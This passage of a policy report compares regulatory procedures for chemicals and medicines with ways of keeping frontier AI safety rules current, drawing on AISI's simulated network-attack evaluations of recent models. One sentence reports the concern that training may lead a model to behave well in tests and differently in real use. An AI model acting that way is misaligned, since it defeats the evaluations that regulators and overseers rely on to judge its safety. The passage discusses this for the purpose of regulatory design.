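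Seats on a committee give more direct power than meetings. EEB's *Captured! The Critical Chemicals Alliance* (2026) describes a body that helps the Commission decide which chemicals and factories deserve public support. Five industry groups and no NGOs sit on its steering board, and companies hold 65 per cent of the places in a core group that decides by vote. The alliance doesn't write REACH rules, so this is evidence about industrial policy more than about restrictions. Its composition alone also can't show that different members would have reached a different outcome. The FDA's panel on Vioxx is more informative because its members' votes are public, and excluding the votes of members with ties to the industry reverses the result.

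### Are fast procedures easier to capture?

Some of the fastest recent changes to EU law suggest that speed can make rulemaking easier for industry to capture. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report for Transparency International EU, examines a law that reduced companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check for abuses in their supply chains. Instead of a public consultation, the Commission held a closed roundtable 20 days before it published the proposal. Of the 110 organisations listed for the roundtable, at least two-thirds represented business and only 13 were NGOs. Transparency International needed 17 months to obtain the list.

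ExxonMobil later described the supply-chain law as "modified because of our advocacy". This is evidence of deliberate action, which the other cases lack, though companies may exaggerate their own influence. People still dispute whether the lighter duties harm the public, so even this case doesn't settle the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) upheld a finding of maladministration in how the Commission prepared this law and other urgent proposals. The Commission had given its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025), another of these proposals, which relaxed environmental rules for farmers,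 became law in 59 days in 2024. The complainants said the Commission had consulted only the farming sector and published its supporting analysis seven months after the law passed.

The Commission replied that its consultation rules are not binding and allow exceptions, and that farmers' protests and a weakening economy required quick action. It has since agreed to record and explain its exceptions. But its new criteria for urgency include a "political context creating a need for urgent action", which almost any proposal could meet.

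Slow procedures also give lobbyists opportunities. Merck had 14 months to negotiate the Vioxx label, and the EPA's long preparation of its emission rules left time for many contacts with lobbyists. By contrast, the EU's warning about AstraZeneca's vaccine came six days after regulators confirmed the signal. They could act so quickly because they already had the reports, a standing committee with rules on conflicts of interest, and a known standard of evidence. The fast-tracked laws, however, saved time by skipping consultation and analysis.

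It also matters whether a change makes the rules stricter or looser. An American drug company can add a warning immediately but needs approval to weaken one. A fast route that can only tighten rules is of little use to a company that wants looser ones, although under Stigler's theory the company might still use it against a competitor.

### How much evidence is enough

An authority that acts on weak evidence will sometimes restrict a harmless product, but if it waits for stronger evidence, it will sometimes leave a dangerous one on sale. How much evidence it should require depends on which mistake does more harm.

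Suppose a justified rule would save €20 million a month after compliance costs, while an unnecessary one would waste €5 million a month. If the authority waits, it will eventually learn for certain whether the product is harmful. If it acts now, it will keep studying the product and lift the rule if it proves unnecessary. Acting now is better on average when the probability of harm is higher than:

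cost of a mistaken rule ÷ (cost of a mistaken rule + cost of waiting)

Waiting six months costs 6 × €20 million = €120 million if the product is harmful. A mistaken rule that lasts 60 months costs 60 × €5 million = €300 million. The threshold is therefore 300 ÷ (300 + 120), or 71 per cent. The table shows how the threshold changes with the two periods.

| | Mistaken rule lasts 60 months | Mistaken rule lasts 12 months |
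|---|---|---|
| Waiting takes 6 months | 71% | 33% |
| Waiting takes 60 months | 20% | 5% |

If acting also closed a factory permanently, at a cost of €600 million, the threshold for acting would rise from 5 per cent to 35 per cent. This partly justifies requiring more evidence for a chemical ban than for a warning on a medicine. Permanent harm from waiting lowers the threshold. PFAS stay in the water long after a factory stops releasing them, so each month of waiting does more harm than is visible in that month.

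Real figures usually cover only one side of the comparison. EEB's *Statement on REACH revision* (2026) cites a study published by the Commission that puts the cost of PFAS pollution at about €440 billion by 2050 if current levels continue. Stopping the releases at source by 2040 would save €110 billion. These figures strongly support acting quickly, but they don't include what it would cost chipmakers or hospitals to do without PFAS.

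The probability of harm is usually in dispute too, so no authority could apply the formula mechanically, but it is still useful for checking whether a procedure requires the right amount of proof. It implies that an authority that expects to wait five years for better data should act on weaker evidence than one that expects to wait six months. REACH tends to do the reverse, because missing data weaken the authority's case for a restriction, however long they would take to obtain. If a company causes the delay by withholding its data, that is a reason to accept even weaker evidence.

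## Which mechanisms could keep AI safety requirements current

A plasticiser's chemistry does not change during a five-year procedure, but AI developers replace their leading models within months. A safety requirement that took five years to write would therefore apply to products very different from the ones that prompted it.

### How frontier AI differs from chemicals and medicines

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Two newer models then beat the faster trend, although AISI couldn't tell whether this was a lasting change or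 a single jump. At the 4.7-month rate, task length would roughly double in the five months that EMA's safety committee typically takes to assess a signal.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines which features made drug approval workable and whether AI shares them. A drug regulator knows which molecule it is judging, which company is responsible and when a trial is under way. It also knows most of the harms to look for, since researchers have measured liver damage from medicines for decades.

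AI fits these conditions badly. Retraining a model or connecting it to new tools can change its risks, so it is unclear when an altered model becomes a new product, or whether reports about one version apply to another. Developers share little about their models and document their own tests inconsistently. Some harms may also have no precedent. Regulators ran stress tests on banks before the 2008 financial crisis, but no scenario included a severe enough fall in house prices. People who test AI likewise look for dangers that somebody has already imagined.

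Carpenter and Ezell also warn that training may encourage a model to behave well in tests and differently in use, which a drug cannot do. A drug that never reaches the market is harmless, but thieves can copy an unreleased model. A model can also do damage while its developer is still testing it, as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed.

Some of these harms would be hard to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone can keep a copy, so a dangerous model would be as hard to remove from circulation as PFAS are from the environment.

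A regulator could find frontier AI developers more easily than every importer of a chemical, because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model and their data centres are hard to hide. As with chemicals, a ban could lead to regrettable substitution, because a developer could train a similar model and give it another name.

### One safeguard, from April to December 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against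 a well-defended one.

In May, a newer version of Mythos completed all of AISI's cyberattack simulations (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*). AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help.

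*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models.

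Suppose a government had decided in April, after the first result, that developers must not give unvetted users access to models with this ability until the safeguards had withstood outside testing. The table adds the durations from the earlier cases to that April date.

| Procedure | Time taken | New safeguard binds |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order, like REACH's safeguard clause | Immediate, with an EU decision within 60 days | April 2026, confirmed or ended by June |
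| Developer revises its own framework, like Anthropic | About a month between versions | May 2026 |
| Regulator's notice to a company, like the FDA's on covid-19 vaccine labels | 69 days | June or July 2026 |
| Capability finding, like an uncontested Candidate List entry | 105 days, excluding the dossier | July or August 2026 |
| Pre-authorised change plan, like Fibresolve's | 130 days to approve the plan | August or September 2026 |
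| Signal review, like a typical EU medicine warning | 8 or 9 months | December 2026 or January 2027 |
| New EU law, like the 2026 AI Act amendments | 250 days from proposal to entry into force | December 2026 or January 2027 |
| Delegated threshold under the AI Act | Over 16 months so far, plus at least 3 for objections | November 2027 at the earliest |
| Harmonised standard, like the first for the AI Act | 41 months | September 2029, and still voluntary |
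| Restriction, like PAHs in clay targets | 57 months, including a year to comply | January 2031 |
| Common specifications, like those for cosmetic devices | 74 months | June 2032 |
| New data requirements, like REACH's for nanomaterials | 87 months | July 2033 |

These dates illustrate the rough timescale and are not forecasts. The cases involved different products and opponents, and their durations are measured from different starting points. AI companies might also fight a restriction on access much harder than drug companies fight a warning. Still, only the first five dates fall before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

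Delay matters more if other developers catch up. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the frontier by six to ten months. At that lag, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI found smaller gaps in later tests, but cautions that open models may not repeat such a large jump so soon. If they do catch up that quickly, a restriction that takes effect in 2029 can't contain the ability that prompted it, though it could still apply to stronger models.

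### What each mechanism would need

| Mechanism | Institution | Data | Legal power | What exists today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated threshold | Agency with technical staff | Training compute and test results | Explicit power to change both the number and what it measures | The European Commission has the power but hasn't used it |
| Capability finding | Government testing laboratory | Access to models before release | Law that attaches duties to a finding | AISI tests without power to impose duties; the US has a voluntary, classified process |
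| Incident signals | Standing safety committee | Standard reports, including near misses, and usage figures | Power to compel reports and order safeguards | EU and Californian reporting duties; New York and Illinois follow in January 2027 |
| Emergency order | Authority able to act within days, and a separate body to review it | Evidence of a specific danger | Power to suspend access, with an expiry date | US export controls; the Commission can restrict models |
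| Change plan | Regulator that approves models | Agreed tests and pass marks | Approval requirement before release | US medical devices, but no equivalent for frontier models |
| Standard with a public fallback | Standards body, and officials able to replace its work | Reliable test methods | Power to write binding rules when standards are late | EU fallback for high-risk systems, unused |
| Audited framework | Independent auditors | Unredacted records and test results | Power to reject weak limits | State laws require frameworks; Illinois adds audits from 2028 |

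### A delegated threshold

Letting an agency update a threshold doesn't help if the threshold is based on the wrong measure. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al.) gives the example of American export controls, which in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

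California nearly repeated the mistake in SB 1047, a bill its governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027. But it also excluded models that cost less than $100 million to train, and only the legislature could have changed the substance of that limit. As computing became cheaper, powerful models could have fallen below the limit and outside the law. If the agency had missed its 2027 deadline, the old compute threshold would have stayed in force.

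In the United States, an agency would need months or years for notice and comment, and often several more months for White House review. It can skip some steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual waiting period for a rule on AI chips. Congress can also set a deadline or shorten the procedure.

The Supreme Court complicated such updates in *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Congress can still explicitly tell an agency to define and update a term, as Bullock and colleagues explain. This is more convincing than the conclusion of Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) that legislators must now get definitions right in the statute because they can no longer leave them to agencies. A power to change the compute figure may not let the agency switch to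 another measure, though, so the law should authorize both changes.

A compute threshold can be updated with little evidence and is hard for companies to manipulate, though governments may set it to suit their own developers. In the April example, updating it would have achieved little even if the Commission had acted at once, because the leading models almost certainly exceed 10^25 FLOP already. The threshold determines which developers have duties, so the duties themselves have to be updated by another mechanism. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) therefore recommends compute as a first filter, followed by tests of what the model can do.

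### A capability finding that triggers fixed duties

The US government has built part of a mechanism that could keep AI safety requirements current. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The Center for American Progress reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

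Two months is fast, but the framework is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out treating it as a licensing or clearance requirement (The Washington Times, 2026). Developers could train their models on the test questions if they were public, which is a good reason to keep them secret, but secrecy about what happens to a model that crosses the threshold is much harder to justify.

Like a hazard finding for a chemical, a finding about capability doesn't require proof that anyone has been harmed. The evidence from Zero Energy is unusually clear, with one model succeeding in every run and an older one in none. But once serious duties depended on such a result, a developer's lawyers would examine the test as closely as the pigment companies examined the density of titanium dioxide. They could point to the misconfiguration that Constantin reports in the test network. A testing body should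 therefore fix known errors and repeat the test before the strictest duties apply.

A developer could capture the testing process by withholding the best version of its model or tools, so testers need full access and enough computing power. They also need to prepare tests well ahead. AISI spent five months on the Zero Energy test, and the models solved it on their first attempt.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, maintain and regularly update a single definition based on capabilities. This would stop state definitions from diverging. The proposal to develop the definition "in consultation with the private sector" is reasonable if companies' comments are public and outside experts also take part.

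As with the Candidate List, the first consequences could be modest. After a first positive test, the developer could have to notify the government and give testers more access. After a repeated result, it could have to restrict access to vetted users and have outsiders check its safeguards. Lawmakers would have to set both levels of duty in advance, or each finding would start a new negotiation.

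### Signals from compulsory incident reports

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, recommends in *Safe before sale* (2023) that developers, and companies that build products on their models, report incidents and near misses. It also suggests an AI ombudsman to record complaints from the public. Near-miss reports are especially important for frontier AI, because a regulator can't wait for several catastrophes before looking for a pattern.

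Medicines regulators can combine thousands of reports about a drug because everyone took the same substance. To be combined in the same way, AI reports would need to identify the model version, the tools connected to it and any later training. AI incident statistics could be better than those for medicines in one respect, because developers who run models on their own servers can count how often people use them. A law could require developers to report these counts along with incidents, but there would be no counts for open-weight models running on private computers.

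This route is the least vulnerable to a company that wants to dispute the science, provided that users and other companies can report too. Its evidence threshold can also be low, because a signal only has to justify an investigation. But waiting for incidents is slow. In April 2026 the warning came from a laboratory test, so a system that accepted only incidents would have had nothing to investigate. The committee would have to treat alarming test results as signals too, much as EMA's committee considers published studies.

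### Emergency orders that lapse unless confirmed

In June 2026 the US government issued an emergency order without most of the safeguards such an order needs. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, with added protections against misuse, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Three days later the administration used export controls to restrict foreign nationals' use of the models, because it feared that people could bypass the protections and use the models to find software flaws to attack. Both models went offline. The government lifted the controls after more than two weeks, according to The American Conservative.

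No other mechanism could have acted within three days of a release. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". PYMNTS reports that industry representatives were reluctant to ask for clearer rules in case the White House imposed export controls on them too. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the same threat backs the voluntary review. A company that depends on officials' goodwill may try to win favour privately, so unclear emergency powers risk regulatory capture as well as unfairness.

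A better law would require the authority to publish its reasons for an order, leaving out details that would help attackers. The order would expire after about 30 days unless a separate body confirmed it, and the company could submit new tests during that time.

The expiry date also makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Suppose investigators need a month to find out whether a model is dangerous. As in the earlier chemical example, a justified order saves €20 million a month and a mistaken one wastes €5 million a month. If a mistaken order ends after a month, issuing it makes sense when the probability of danger is above 20 per cent. If it would last five years, the probability would have to be above 94 per cent.

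An emergency order works only while somebody controls access to the model. Regulators could order Anthropic to take a model off its servers, but they couldn't delete copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Change plans and an FDA for AI

A predetermined change plan needs a regulator that approves the original product, and several proposals would create one. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and concluded that foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products rely on, were at least as complex and novel as the FDA's riskiest class of devices. It recommended requiring approval before release, with the developer having to prove that the model is safe.

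*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme based on how the United States certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model above a compute threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for that model, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and the regulator would check the results before allowing a release.

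Approval regulation can keep requirements current because a regulator can ask the next applicant for a new test without amending the law. Carpenter and Ezell stress that companies take such requests seriously because the regulator can refuse approval. Drug companies also behave well because they will need approval for their next product. The regulator has less leverage once a product is on sale. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 31 per cent of their commitments to do follow-up studies.

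Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out requiring approval for frontier AI, but they want regulators to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve testing methods first. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* argues that the FDA's approach works best for a particular application, such as reading scans, because testers can check whether it does that job safely. A general-purpose model has no single job to test.

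The strongest practical objection to approval is delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could slow progress across the economy, and that large companies can survive a long review more easily than start-ups. The Ada Lovelace Institute also accepts that high compliance costs could favour established companies. A 130-day review might be tolerable for a medical device that stays on sale for a decade, but it would take up much of the commercial life of a model that its developer replaces within a year. Approval is therefore easier to defend for the few models that show a dangerous capability than for every large model.

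For those few, change plans could avoid repeated reviews of routine updates, such as new training data for a filter that blocks hacking requests. A plan should end when the model gains a dangerous new ability. A plan approved for GPT-5.6 Sol, which never broke into Zero Energy, could not sensibly cover a successor that did so every time. Companies could also use change plans without a licence. *Update Opacity* (2026) suggests that the AI Act's combination of requirements set in advance, monitoring, and new duties after a substantial change could become a voluntary scheme for any AI system.

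### Standards with a public fallback

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) examines how specific each safety requirement should be and who should specify it. It considers these questions for nine practices, including testing models, protecting their weights and monitoring misuse. The paper recommends starting with broad principles and close supervision, quickly expanding regulators' expertise, and introducing more specific rules as the science matures.

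A standard-setting procedure that takes 41 months is too slow for a test of hacking ability, but it could suit practices that change less often, such as keeping an incident log or controlling access to model weights. Broad principles are also risky, because a regulator without enough experts would have to accept the developer's interpretation of them.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a different source of expertise. The government would set the outcomes it wants, and licensed private regulators would compete to write the technical requirements and supervise AI companies. A regulator that failed to achieve those outcomes could lose its licence. Competition might produce better tests quickly, and the government wouldn't have to write each one.

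But AI companies would choose their regulators, as device makers choose notified bodies, and could favour the least demanding. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model of this problem to show that if the government pays private regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies adapt to how closely they expect to be watched, and regulators have less reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss something they should have found. That depends on the government discovering the failure, which is difficult if the harm is rare or, as at PIP, hidden.

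A public fallback limits these risks only if officials can write the requirement themselves. They should start drafting it when they request the standard, since the Commission could do little once the standards for high-risk AI were late. The fallback should also require less evidence than a new restriction, because lawmakers have already decided that the duty is necessary.

### Developers' frameworks under audit

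OpenAI used its framework to respond to the cyber threat before any of the public procedures in the table could have produced a permanent rule. The framework reserves the "Critical" level for models that can, for example, carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal. Before releasing an Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out this level, so it tested its safeguards and security more heavily. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical at launch, and AISI's results supported the rating.

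OpenAI did not wait for proof of danger before acting, which is sensible when the risk is severe. But it also decided what counted as Critical and whether its safeguards were good enough for release. AISI's published results came out about two weeks after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra and cover what the models can do with those safeguards switched off.

Audits would be more useful if auditors could check that second decision, which the Illinois law doesn't require them to do. A regulator could fill the gap if it had the power to reject a loosened limit unless the developer supplied new evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute also proposes that the industry pay compulsory fees and that regulators hire the outside evaluators. Companies would still pay for the work, but they could no longer choose the evaluator most likely to pass them.

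### Uncertainty and immature science

Frequent updates could make it hard for companies to plan a training run that lasts months. Arnold and Bernardo take this concern seriously, as well as the concerns that an agency will extend its powers or lack the knowledge to use them well. They recommend regular review dates, advance notice, and a clause limiting what updates may do. The clause might allow an agency to regulate only models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a named risk. The agency then couldn't use a law about catastrophes to regulate ordinary chatbots.

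These limits are worth having, but review dates alone would be too slow. A yearly review held in March 2026 would have come a month too early to consider Mythos Preview. The agency also needs a way to act between reviews, with a higher standard of evidence or a short expiry date to discourage casual use. The confusion in June 2026 arose because companies were struggling with an unpublished standard and an improvised penalty, so it is a poor argument against updating. A known procedure would have given them more certainty.

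A law could also lock in a test that becomes outdated. If a legislature had named The Last Ones as its measure of dangerous hacking ability in April, the test would have separated Mythos Preview from its rivals for only a few weeks. A law can avoid this by describing the ability that matters, such as taking over a company network without human help, and letting an agency maintain the list of tests. Each test could have an expiry date, so that the agency would have to decide whether to keep it. AISI already replaces its own tests. In April it warned that networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models, and by November it had built a harder test.
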